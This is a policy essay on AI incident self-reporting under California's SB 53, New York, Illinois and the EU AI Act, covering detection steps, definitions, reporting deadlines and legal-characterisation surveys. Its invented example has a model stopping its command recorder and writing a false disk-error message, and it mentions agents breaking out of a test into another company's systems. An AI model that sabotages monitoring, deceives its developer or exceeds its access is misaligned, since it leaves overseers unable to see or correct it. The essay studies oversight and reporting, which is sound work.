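# Recognising reportable AI events: why self-reporting fails and how to design triggers that engineers notice

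## What a duty to self-report asks of the people who do the work

Several jurisdictions now require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to tell a public authority when certain things go wrong. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if the developer believes there is an imminent threat of death or injury, as the news site CalMatters (2025) reported. New York and the European Union have comparable duties. In a self-reporting regime like these, the company must detect the event itself and report it, so reporting depends on the employee who first comes across the evidence, who is usually not a lawyer.

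In an invented example, an engineer at a frontier developer is checking the overnight results of a coding evaluation, four hundred runs in which a new model repairs faulty software. In run 212, the process that records the model's commands stopped and restarted eleven minutes later. The run ended with a good score. She has seen the recorder crash before, usually because a disk was full, so she opens a low-priority ticket in the bug tracker, repeats the run without problems and moves on.

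The recorder may have stopped because the disk was full, or the model may have stopped it. A model's subversion of its developer's monitoring can amount to a critical safety incident, under conditions that the next section sets out. If this was one, the company holds evidence of a reportable event but will not report it. The engineer hid nothing. She competently checked whether the result was valid, but never considered whether run 212 should be reported to the state of California.

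### Why governments rely on companies to report

The basic case for self-reporting is that the company has information the government lacks. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) made this case before SB 53 existed. The public AI Incident Database already held more than 2,000 reports of AI failures, but it covered tangible harms from systems in use and left out vulnerabilities and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not). A government could learn about those only from the developers.

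The gap is widest for models that a company uses only in-house. A public product attracts complaints, press coverage and scrutiny from outside researchers, but an internal model attracts none of these. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that information about an internal model leaves the company only when the company chooses to disclose it. They contrast this with nuclear power, where the American regulator keeps inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies must submit trial protocols before testing starts. AI regulators have no equivalent, and they would need inside information just to know what to demand.

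In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study that California's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that incident reporting is also attractive because it is comparatively cheap for everyone. A company bears the cost of a report only when something happens, and the agency can wait for reports instead of monitoring continuously. The total cost can still be large, however, and the same study cites an estimate in the billions of dollars for running the American cyber-incident scheme over ten years.

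If an agency waits for companies to report events, it is likely to miss any event that the company misses. Bommasani and colleagues recognise this difficulty. They note evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting elsewhere, for instance of adverse reactions to vaccines, and add that a reporting company "must be equipped to monitor for the reportable event". They give that condition only half a sentence, although meeting it is most of the work.

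### Five steps from event to report

Five things have to happen before a report reaches the authority, each depending on the one before. Developers publish little about who does what, but in a company with a working incident process the labour usually divides roughly like this:

1. The event leaves a record. The engineers who build the evaluation software and the logging systems settle this, often months earlier, when they choose what to store and for how long. Privacy limits what they can keep, and Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, warn that the memory systems of AI agents may not let an investigator trace what happened. In the invented case, all that remains is an eleven-minute hole.

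2. Someone notices the record. Software does much of the first sifting. Sidhu and colleagues describe filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs as it runs, slower classifiers that re-examine whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs. People then have to sort the alerts.

3. Someone interprets it as possibly reportable. This usually falls to the same person: an evaluation engineer, a red-teamer (someone who attacks a model to find its weaknesses) or whoever is on call. She need not know the law. She needs only a suspicion that the event might be somebody else's business.

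4. Someone escalates it, passing it to a person with the authority to assess it, typically an incident lead or a safety team. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) quotes OpenAI as having escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations, with coordination across research, engineering, safety, legal, communications and policy teams. For Google DeepMind the institute found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents.

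5. Someone judges it reportable and files the report. Lawyers and compliance staff normally make this reportability determination, with researchers explaining what the model did.

Recognising an event requires both noticing it and interpreting it correctly. The engineer in the example noticed the gap but interpreted it as a bug. Software cannot be relied on even to notice events. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. That figure covers only incidents that somebody eventually found.

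Responsibility can also span more than one company, since the first sign of trouble may appear at a customer or a cloud provider. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) therefore lists clear handoffs and escalation paths between developers, platform providers and deployers among the conditions for an effective response.

The chance that a reportable event ends in a report is the product of the chances at the five steps, each conditional on the steps before it:

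P(report) = P(recorded) × P(noticed, if recorded) × P(interpreted as possibly reportable, if noticed) × P(escalated, if so interpreted) × P(judged reportable and filed, if escalated)

The figures below are illustrative, not measurements. They follow 1,000 events that really are reportable.

| Step | Chance at this step | Events still on course for a report |
|---|---|---|
| The event leaves a record | 0.8 | 800 |
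| Someone notices it | 0.6 | 480 |
| Someone interprets it as possibly reportable | 0.4 | 192 |
| Someone escalates it | 0.8 | 154 |
| Someone judges it reportable and files | 0.9 | 138 |

The product is about 0.14, so the authority hears of roughly one event in seven, even though no single step looks disastrous. If the company raises the chance of correct interpretation from 0.4 to 0.8, the overall figure doubles to about 0.28. If it makes only escalation perfect, the figure rises to about 0.17, and if the lawyers are flawless too, it reaches 0.19. Bringing a step to certainty multiplies the result by one over its present chance, which is 2.5 for interpretation and 1.25 for escalation. The arrangements that OpenAI lists, the response leads and the rotations, mostly come into play after someone has raised an alarm, which is where there is least to gain on these numbers.

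In real companies, several people may look at the same log, which gives better odds than a single chain. If two engineers each have a 0.24 chance of noticing and correctly interpreting the event, and their chances are independent, at least one of them will do so 42% of the time, and the overall figure rises from 0.14 to 0.24. But independence is a generous assumption, because two colleagues who have both watched the recorder crash a dozen times will probably explain the gap in the same way.

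The steps also affect one another. A company could quickly raise the interpretation figure by telling staff to flag anything odd, but the people who receive the flags would then have more to sort and would miss some real events. Sidhu and colleagues expect sensitivity and workload to become harder to balance as AI systems and their monitors grow.

### Three reasons for silence

When no report arrives, the authority cannot tell whether nothing happened, nobody recognised the event, somebody recognised it and concealed it, or somebody judged it to be outside the rule.

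Run 212 is an unrecognised event. Nobody considered reporting it and decided against it, so it would help to make such events easier to recognise, through better logs, a trigger written in terms that an engineer would notice, or a colleague whose job is to ask. The same goes for a flag that sits unread in a queue. Although one person did recognise that event, nobody chose to keep it quiet, and the people who could have acted on it never saw the flag.

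Someone who conceals an event knows that it is or may be reportable, so remedies for concealment try to change that person's choice by making silence riskier or speaking up safer. SB 53 makes speaking up safer for some employees. According to CalMatters, it protects whistleblowers whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents. New York's law had no such protection when Kwon and Casper compared the two in January 2026. Such protection helps an employee who is afraid to report what she knows, but not one who mistakes a reportable event for a routine fault such as a full disk.

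Specialists may also assess an event and correctly judge that the rule doesn't cover it. Staying silent is then lawful, and only a change to the rule would make such an event reportable. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) built a set of escalation criteria, tested it on ten incidents and variations on them, and compared it with existing law. They found that most legal triggers require confirmed harm. A developer may see its model help someone towards a weapon but have no way of seeing what that person did next, because the harm happens outside its systems. Its lawyers can then correctly conclude that they have nothing to file.

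The specialists may also be wrong, or lean towards the convenient answer. The remedy is a second opinion, which requires them to record their decisions that an event is not reportable, and someone outside the team to read those records. Drawing on an earlier AI rule in New York, Bommasani and colleagues warn that when a company alone decides whether a rule applies to it, the result may be widespread "null compliance", in which no company visibly complies and outsiders cannot tell whether any had to.

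### What penalties can reach

A penalty for failing to report mainly deters concealment, where someone is knowingly choosing between reporting and staying silent. It may also push a hesitant lawyer to file in a borderline case. It cannot directly influence the engineer who opened a bug ticket, because she didn't realise she had a choice to make. Even the deadline may not apply in her case. METR's *Frontier AI regulations*, a guide from an organisation that evaluates frontier models, describes the reporting period under SB 53 as starting when the developer discovers the incident. It is harder to say how far the law treats a company as having discovered what one employee saw and misread.

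The threat of a large fine gives a developer some reason to train its engineers and pay people to read logs, but economists who studied the same problem in environmental law found that ordinary fines are a poor way to bring violations to light. Much of the theory of self-reporting assumed that the offender knows of the offence. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, observe that this is true in the standard model by Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell but often false for real firms. One oil company had to monitor 140,000 points for leaks at just four Texas sites. The Coors brewery learned only through its own costly review that spilled beer was giving off illegal ethanol emissions. Colorado then used Coors's disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines for emissions the state would never have known about otherwise.

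In Pfaff and Sanchirico's model, a firm cannot fix a problem until it has looked for it, and looking makes the regulator more likely to find out too. Suppose a leak does $100 of damage and would cost $60 to fix. The regulator learns of it with probability 0.5 if the firm has investigated and 0.2 if it has not. The regulator sets the fine at $200, so a firm that knows about its leak expects to pay $100, the amount of the damage, if it leaves the leak alone. It will therefore spend the $60 on the repair. A firm that never looks expects to pay only 0.2 × $200, or $40, so it expects to save $20 by not investigating, even if the investigation itself is free.

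Pfaff and Sanchirico's benchmark solution is a higher fine for firms that did not investigate. In the example, the fine would be 500, which raises the expected cost of not looking to 100. But a regulator can rarely observe how hard a firm looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest stand-ins, such as how the violation came to light and whether the firm disclosed it.

Their model concerns fines for damage, not for missing reports, and it treats the firm as a single decision-maker. Whoever sets the budget for log review might make this calculation, but an engineer who misreads a log does not. SB 53 contains something close to a fine for not looking, since a developer that breaks its own published safety framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to METR. If the framework promised a weekly review of evaluation logs, skipping the review could be a violation whatever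 the logs contained. The weakness is that the developer writes the framework and can promise less.

Some American states have also tried leniency, giving legal protection to firms that audited themselves and reported what they found. Guerrero and Innes compared industries across states from 1989 to 2003 and found that limited protection tended to reduce toxic pollution, while sweeping immunity raised it because firms had less reason to prevent violations. Pollution is an indirect measure of honest reporting, and AI incidents are much rarer than emissions, so the result applies only loosely to AI. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to be lenient with a developer that finds run 212 in its own archive and files late, but not with one that knew at the time.

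## What current AI rules and company frameworks make reportable

Whether run 212 was reportable depends on a definition that three American states now share. California enacted it first, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and New York and Illinois then adopted the same wording. A "critical safety incident" is any one of the following:

1. Someone without authorisation accesses, changes or copies out a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves), and this "results in death or bodily injury".
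2. Harm occurs through "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. The developer suffers a "loss of control" of a frontier model, and someone dies or is injured because of it.
4. A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. It must do this "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and the manner must be one that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

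"Catastrophic risk" is defined separately as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

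Secondary accounts of these categories differ, perhaps because SB 53 defines the term twice. The reporting duty uses the definition above, while the whistleblower part of the act uses a wider one, in which a theft of weights counts even if it leads only to property damage. The wider definition helps determine which employees are protected but does not expand what the company must report.

The duty applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The civil penalty applies only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, so a smaller company must report but faces no fine under the act for failing to. Models that a company uses only in-house also count, and the state must ask on its reporting form whether an incident involved internal use.

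### What an engineer can see

An engineer reading a log sees facts, and other people later add the information and judgements needed to classify an event as a "critical safety incident". The table splits each of the four categories into its parts. This division is an interpretation, since the statute does not number its elements, and some could be placed differently.

| Category | Element | Kind |
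|---|---|---|
| Weights | Someone accessed, changed or copied the weights without authorisation | Observable, in access and transfer logs |
| Weights | A person died or was injured | Learned later from outside |
| Weights | The breach led to the injury | Conclusion |
| Catastrophic harm | The model helped with a weapon, or carried out an attack or crime | Observable, in transcripts and action logs |
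| Catastrophic harm | The help was "expert-level", or human oversight was not "meaningful" | Conclusion |
| Catastrophic harm | More than 50 people died or suffered serious injury, or damage passed $1 billion | Learned later from outside |
| Catastrophic harm | The model "materially" contributed | Conclusion |
| Loss of control | The developer lost control of the model | Conclusion |
| Loss of control | A person died or was injured | Learned later from outside |
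| Loss of control | The loss of control caused the injury | Conclusion |
| Deception | A control or monitor stopped working, or the model got round it | Observable, in system logs |
| Deception | The model subverted it by deceiving the developer | Conclusion |
| Deception | The setting was not an evaluation designed to elicit this | Observable, usually, from the test plan |
| Deception | The event demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Conclusion |

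Half of the fourteen elements are conclusions, and every category includes something an engineer cannot observe. The act never defines "loss of control", so even an engineer who has read it has to decide what the term means. The natural reading of the catastrophic-harm category is that the harm itself must reach the scale of 50 people or $1 billion, though the text does not say so explicitly.

Stolen weights are the clearest case of an event that can be observed but is not reportable on that basis alone. Even if a security engineer is certain that someone has copied the company's best model to a server abroad, the weights category does not apply until the theft leads to a death or an injury. The developer may never learn what the thieves did with their copy.

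*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that three of the four categories require actual harm. Only the fourth, deception, could cover a harmless event such as run 212. The engineer on that run already knows two of the facts this category requires: the recorder stopped, and the test, which was of software repair, was not designed to elicit sabotage. Somebody still has to conclude that the model stopped the recorder, that it did so deceptively, and that this demonstrates a materially higher risk of something that could kill more than 50 people.

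Arnold and Llerena consider the last of these the hardest to satisfy, because most improvements in a model's capability raise the possible consequences of its actions. They doubt that it covers even the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of the company Hugging Face. They also object that the definition requires someone to decide whether a model deceived anyone before an event becomes reportable. That decision usually takes an investigation, and reports are meant to give the government the information it needs to investigate.

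There is a case for using the narrow wording to decide what should reach the government, because recorders crash all the time and an emergency agency that received a report of every crash would soon stop reading them. That is not a reason for a company to ask its engineers to look for "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is what it does if it simply circulates the statutory text to its staff.

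California's reporting form adds a smaller obstacle because a developer must decide, at least provisionally, that an incident qualifies before it can fill in the form. Under the state's act, a report includes the date, a short plain statement of what happened and the reasons the incident qualifies. Members of the public can use the same channel, but the state is required to review only developers' reports.

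The version of New York's law that the governor signed in December 2025 covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of increased risk of critical harm", according to the National Law Review, even if nobody had been hurt. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) then replaced this definition with California's four categories. The earlier definition required one judgement about risk, whereas the four categories require several.

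### What Europe counts as a serious incident

The EU AI Act starts from harm. Article 3(49) defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
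- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition is much broader than the American one on harm, since it covers harm to a single person's health, even if the AI led to it only indirectly. But it has no equivalent of the deception category, so if the model did sabotage the recorder in run 212 and nothing else happened, the event would not be a serious incident.

Two articles require providers to report incidents that meet this definition. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. They must track serious incidents, document them and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, and where appropriate to national authorities. The article sets no deadline in days. Article 73 applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants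 or assess credit. They must notify the national market surveillance authority, which polices product safety, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. The report is due as soon as the provider establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

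The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document by which providers can show that they comply, supplies the deadlines that Article 55 lacks. Under its Commitment 9, a company sends a first report within:

- two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a theft of weights or a model's copying itself out
- 10 days for a death
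- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The five-day category comes closest to something an engineer can see. A company that finds its model weights copied to an outside server has reason to treat that as reportable without waiting for an injury, although in California the discovery alone would not be enough.

Commitment 9 also covers how a company should look for incidents, which the American statutes leave to the developer. Signatories are to review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easy for customers and users to report problems. Nearly all of these sources report harm that has already happened outside the company. Near misses appear only as supporting data in reports on other, serious incidents. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious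 incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes the matching template that the Commission published in November 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code, and xAI signed its safety and security chapter, which contains Commitment 9. Meta declined to sign, but Article 55 still binds it.

European law is less clear than American law about unreleased models. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before release (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Code refers to incidents along a model's entire life cycle, but a developer could argue that an unreleased model isn't yet a general-purpose model under the Act. Run 212 involved a new model under test, so it might fall outside the European rules for this reason too.

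### Which duties apply in December 2026

California's reporting duty has applied since 1 January 2026, and the European duties on general-purpose models since August 2025. New York's law will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's governor signed that state's bill on 6 July 2026, and most of it will also take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. In New York and Illinois, a large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

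The Digital Omnibus, an EU amending regulation of July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). It did not change the text of Article 73, which covers incident reporting. But Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the law firm Pinsent Masons, writing when the deal was still provisional, listed incident reporting among the rules that would be delayed. The National Law Review notes that the duties on general-purpose models were not delayed. These duties matter most to a frontier developer.

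The Omnibus changed who will receive some of the postponed reports. If one company makes both the general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it, the report will generally go to the AI Office, which passes the information to the national authority (Council of the EU, 2026). A frontier developer selling a hiring tool that runs on its own model would then deal with one European regulator. Guidance on what Article 73 means in practice is also late. The European Commission consulted on a draft in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025) but had not published a final version as of the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

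| Rule | Deadline | What starts the clock | Recipient | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | "Discovering" the incident | Office of Emergency Services | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | Facts that support a reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | Starts 1 January 2027 |
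| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | Not specified | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force |
| EU Code, Commitment 9 | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Awareness that the company's model was involved | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force for signatories |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | At once, and within 2, 10 or 15 days | A causal link or its reasonable likelihood; awareness of the incident for the outer limit | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |

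New York and Illinois also share California's 24-hour deadline for reporting emergencies. In all three states, the 24 hours start only when the developer "discovers" that an incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, so the developer must first recognise both the incident and its danger. It must also work out whom to contact, because the report goes to whichever authority suits the case, such as the police, and not necessarily to the agency that handles other incident reports.

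### What starts the clock

For an event that nobody has recognised, when the reporting period starts matters more than how long it lasts, because a report cannot be overdue before the period has started. Summaries of these laws mostly focus on the length.

Suppose the model in run 212 did sabotage its recorder, and every element of the deception category is met. The engineer sees the gap on 2 March and opens her bug ticket. On 13 April a colleague cleaning up old files finds a second log. It shows that the model issued the command that stopped the recorder and then wrote a false error message about a full disk. He attaches the log to the ticket as a curiosity. On 27 April the safety team reads the ticket and concludes that the model deceived its developer. On 5 May the lawyers determine that the event is reportable.

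| Starting point | Date it occurs | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery, if seeing the gap counts (California) | 2 March | 17 March |
| Facts that support a reasonable belief (Illinois, and one route in New York) | 13 April | 16 April |
| A determination (the other route in New York) | 5 May | 8 May |
| Discovery, if it means understanding what happened (California) | 27 April | 12 May |

One event thus has four possible due dates spread over eight weeks. The earliest and latest come from two readings of "discovering" in California's act, which does not define the word. The act requires a report within 15 days of discovering "the critical safety incident", which suggests that the developer must have recognised the event as a critical safety incident. On that reading, a company has no deadline for an event that it has logged but misread. On the opposite reading, the 15 days would start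 from a gap that any competent engineer would have attributed to a full disk, which seems harsh.

A reporting deadline that runs from the company's determination that an incident has occurred is the easiest to apply, because a dated memo shows when it began. It also keeps the agency from receiving reports based on a misread log. But the company controls the date, so a slow review postpones the duty to report, and an event that never reaches the lawyers never triggers it. New York nearly made this its only rule. The governor's signing memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces, described a deadline of 72 hours from the determination and mentioned no other starting point. The New York State Senate bill restored the alternative of counting the 72 hours from the developer's "learning facts sufficient to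 establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred.

Because the text joins the two routes with "or", a developer could argue that meeting either deadline is enough. A regulator would presumably answer that the earlier deadline applies. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* avoids this dispute by omitting the determination route and keeping only the one based on facts.

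The Illinois wording comes closest to covering a company that has the facts but hasn't interpreted them. The test is whether the facts would support a reasonable belief, and on its face it doesn't require anyone at the company to hold that belief. In the example, the deadline passes on 16 April, eleven days before the safety team understands what the ticket contains, so the company is in breach without knowing it. The rule won't help the colleague with the second log recognise the problem, but it gives his employer a reason to have someone read such tickets promptly.

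The Illinois clock still has two limits. First, the facts on 2 March were a stopped process, a restart and a familiar innocent explanation. These probably do not support a reasonable belief in anything worse than a bug, so the law would not yet have required the engineer's employer to report what she failed to suspect. Second, the clock depends on "the frontier developer learning facts". A company learns things through its employees, but the statute does not settle whether the knowledge of the colleague who found the second log would be imputed to the company. Companies may fairly complain that facts look more sufficient in hindsight than they did in April. All three states reduce this problem by letting a developer amend its report later, which makes a cautious early filing less risky.

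The European Code's reporting deadline depends on interpretation in a different way, because it runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. If a developer reads about a power cut on Monday and learns on Friday that its model played a part, the two days run from Friday. This is reasonable for a company that supplies thousands of customers and cannot trace every outage, but it also means that the deadline never starts if the developer never connects its model to the incident.

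One American duty follows a schedule, so it doesn't depend on anyone recognising an event. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Run 212 might have reached the state as one line in a summary if whoever wrote the assessment had asked for a list of monitoring failures, but the statutes do not require the assessment to include one.

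### What the companies' own frameworks tell staff

Engineers are more likely to follow their employer's procedures than to read a statute, so the content of those procedures matters. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a framework that includes their approach to "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". New York will require them to describe in detail how they handle such incidents, and Illinois will require a framework from 2028.

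Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published frameworks before California's law applied, and their 2025 editions mostly cover what a model can do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), staff test models for dangerous capabilities, and an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and recommends safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) uses "early warning" evaluations with alert thresholds set below the level at which a capability becomes critical. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) assesses models by whether they would enable particular catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity or in chemical and biological weapons. An engineer at any of these companies could learn from its framework that an alarming test score needs to be escalated. That guidance would not cover run 212, which produced a good score on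 a harmless test.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 2.2, May 2025) provided an anonymous way to raise concerns with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, and a way to bypass that officer and go to the board. OpenAI's framework let any employee raise concerns through a separate company policy. Both routes exist for suspected breaches of the framework. They suit an employee who believes her company skipped a required test, but someone whose recorder has crashed is unlikely to think of using them.

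Two of the frameworks did cover events. Anthropic committed to preparing and rehearsing procedures for incidents such as a theft of weights or a severe jailbreak (a technique that defeats a model's safeguards). xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) said that if the company learned of an imminent threat of a significantly harmful event, including loss of control, it would notify law enforcement, cut off the accounts involved and, if necessary, shut the system down. These plans are sensible, but they assume that someone has already recognised the emergency. Google DeepMind's framework envisaged telling governments when a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated risk to public safety, so this trigger again depends on a capability rather than an event. This is consistent with the Future of Life Institute's search for a serious-incident procedure at the company,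 which found none.

All five editions predate the signing of SB 53 on 29 September 2025, so none assigns anyone to decide whether an event is a critical safety incident. They also don't list the ordinary-looking signs that should prompt an engineer to ask a question, such as a monitor that stops during a run, and they set no deadline for her to pass on a suspicion. Later documents may fill some of these gaps. Anthropic published a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* for California in December 2025 that covers its response to safety incidents, and the act requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. Internal manuals can also be far more specific than published documents, and the act allows developers to redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets and security.

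The only notice California requires a developer to give its staff directly covers their rights and responsibilities under the whistleblower provisions. The developer must give this notice clearly to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, either by displaying it permanently at work or by providing it in writing once a year. That group may not include an engineer who tests how well a model repairs software. Recipients will learn that their employer may not punish them for speaking up, but the act does not require the notice to explain what a critical safety incident looks like.

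## How people decide that an event is a legal matter

If her employer never explains what a critical safety incident looks like, an engineer has to work out for herself that a stopped recorder might be a legal matter. People face the same kind of judgement when a landlord ignores a leak or a shop refuses a refund. Researchers use the term "legal characterisation" for a person's judgement that a problem is a legal matter and not, say, bad luck or a technical fault. They study it mainly to find out why so many people with a sound legal claim never ask for legal help.

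### Naming, blaming and claiming

In 1980–81 William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat described how an injury becomes a dispute. A person must first recognise that a situation is harming them (naming), then hold someone else responsible (blaming), and then take the grievance to that party (claiming). A tenant with a cough names her injury when she realises that the damp in her flat is making her ill. She blames when she decides that the landlord should have repaired the roof, and she claims when she asks him to pay. If she thinks the winter weather caused her cough, no dispute begins.

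In *Legal capability and access to civil justice*, Pleasence and Balmer point out that people do not always go through these stages in order. They also single out a part of naming they call framing, in which people decide what sort of problem they have. The tenant might see her damp flat as a moral wrong or a legal one, and each view suggests a different remedy.

The engineer on run 212 saw that something had gone wrong, but she blamed the disk, so she had no grievance against anyone and nothing to escalate.

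In her 1999 book *Paths to Justice*, the British legal scholar Hazel Genn defined a "justiciable" problem as one that raises legal issues, whether or not the person sees them as legal or uses the justice system. Her definition gave researchers a way to count problems that people never recognise as legal. Similarly, an event is reportable if it meets the conditions of a reporting duty, even if nobody has noticed.

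### What people call their own problems

Genn's definition shapes legal needs surveys, which ask the public about problems that the law could help to resolve. Interviewers refer to "everyday problems" and avoid the word "legal", because people would otherwise leave out problems they had never thought of as legal (Ames, Gallop and colleagues, 2024, *Legal Problem and Resolution Survey 2023 Summary report*).

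One such survey was the English and Welsh Civil and Social Justice Panel Survey. In 2010 its interviewers spoke face to face with 3,806 people in 2,318 households (Denvir, Balmer and Pleasence, 2013, *When legal rights are not a reality*), and a second wave followed in 2012. Respondents reported disputes with neighbours, shops, employers and landlords, and said what kind of problem each one was. *What makes a legal problem?* (Balmer, Denvir and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across the two waves, respondents called only 11% of the problems legal. They called 47% bad luck, 18% bureaucratic, 14% moral and 12% social. These shares add up to more than 100%, so some problems must have had more than one label.

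Later surveys also found that only a minority of people saw their problem as legal. In the Ministry of Justice's 2023 survey of 10,324 adults, 11% of those with a problem had seen it as legal when it began, while 75% had not. The share who had seen it as legal was higher for problems with a home the person owned (31%) and for relationship breakdown (23%). The previous edition, in 2014–15, found 25% overall, but Ames and colleagues warn against comparing surveys that used different methods.

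The labels people are offered probably matter too. The Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulation of lawyers in England and Wales, ran a survey with the Law Society in 2023. Legal Futures reported that only 15% of people with a contentious issue identified it as legal. The most common description was economic or financial, at 27%, and just 16% described the issue as bad luck.

The label matters because people who see a problem as legal are more likely to get legal help and less likely to handle the problem alone. In statistical modelling of the panel survey, the estimated rate of lawyer use was 19% for problems that people saw as legal and 7% for the others. The share of people who handled the problem alone was 44% for problems seen as legal and 59% for the others. In a later survey in the Australian state of Victoria, people obtained legal advice for 35% of the problems they saw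 as legal and 14% of the others.

These are associations, so seeing a problem as legal may not be what sends people to a lawyer. People may call a problem legal because they have already seen a lawyer, and serious problems may prompt both the label and the visit. But the type of problem does not fully explain the link. After accounting for problem type, the analysis summarised in the Legal Services Board's *How People Resolve ‘Legal’ Problems* still found that the two key factors in how people responded were whether they saw the problem as legal and what they expected a solution to cost. Whether they felt that they knew their rights made little difference.

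Use of the general advice sector, which includes charities such as Citizens Advice, was 5% whether or not people saw their problem as legal. People apparently do not need to recognise a problem as legal to take it to a service that handles all sorts of problems.

### An experiment with stakes, fault and position

Surveys of real problems cannot easily show why people see one problem as legal and another as bad luck, because the features of a problem tend to occur together. A divorce, for example, usually involves more money than a faulty kettle and also has to go through a court. Balmer and colleagues separated some of these features with a vignette experiment, in which people respond to short invented scenarios whose details the researchers vary at random.

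They recruited 1,803 people from a panel that represents American households. Each person read three scenarios, 5,409 in all, about a money problem with the tax authorities, an employer and a relative handling a dead person's estate. Three details varied at random:

- who had made the error, the respondent or the other side
- who owed the money, the respondent or the other side
- how much was at stake, in 16 steps from $500 to $50,000

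Respondents then said whether the situation was a legal matter and what they would do about it. They called 78.4% of the scenarios legal. With $7,500 at stake, the figure was 84.4% for estates, 78.9% for employment and 75.9% for tax. Balmer and colleagues suggest that the figure was highest for estates because people know these cases go through a court, whereas tax and employment disputes often go through internal procedures that feel less legal.

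In the model that Balmer and colleagues fitted to the answers, each tenfold increase in the amount at stake roughly doubled the odds that a respondent would call a tax problem legal. For a respondent who owes tax through his own mistake, the published coefficients imply a 56% chance that he calls the problem legal if he owes $500, 74% if he owes $7,500 and 84% if he owes $50,000. Most of the rise comes between $500 and $7,500, which would fit the idea that people see a problem as legal only once it reaches a certain seriousness.

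Neither who was at fault nor who owed the money had a clear effect by itself, although Balmer and colleagues had expected people to see more law when they were at fault or owed the money. When the other side had made the error and also owed the respondent money, 83.5% of answers were "legal", compared with 78.0% to 78.6% for the other three combinations. The difference is small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.036), so it is weak evidence that people turn to the law when they feel wronged.

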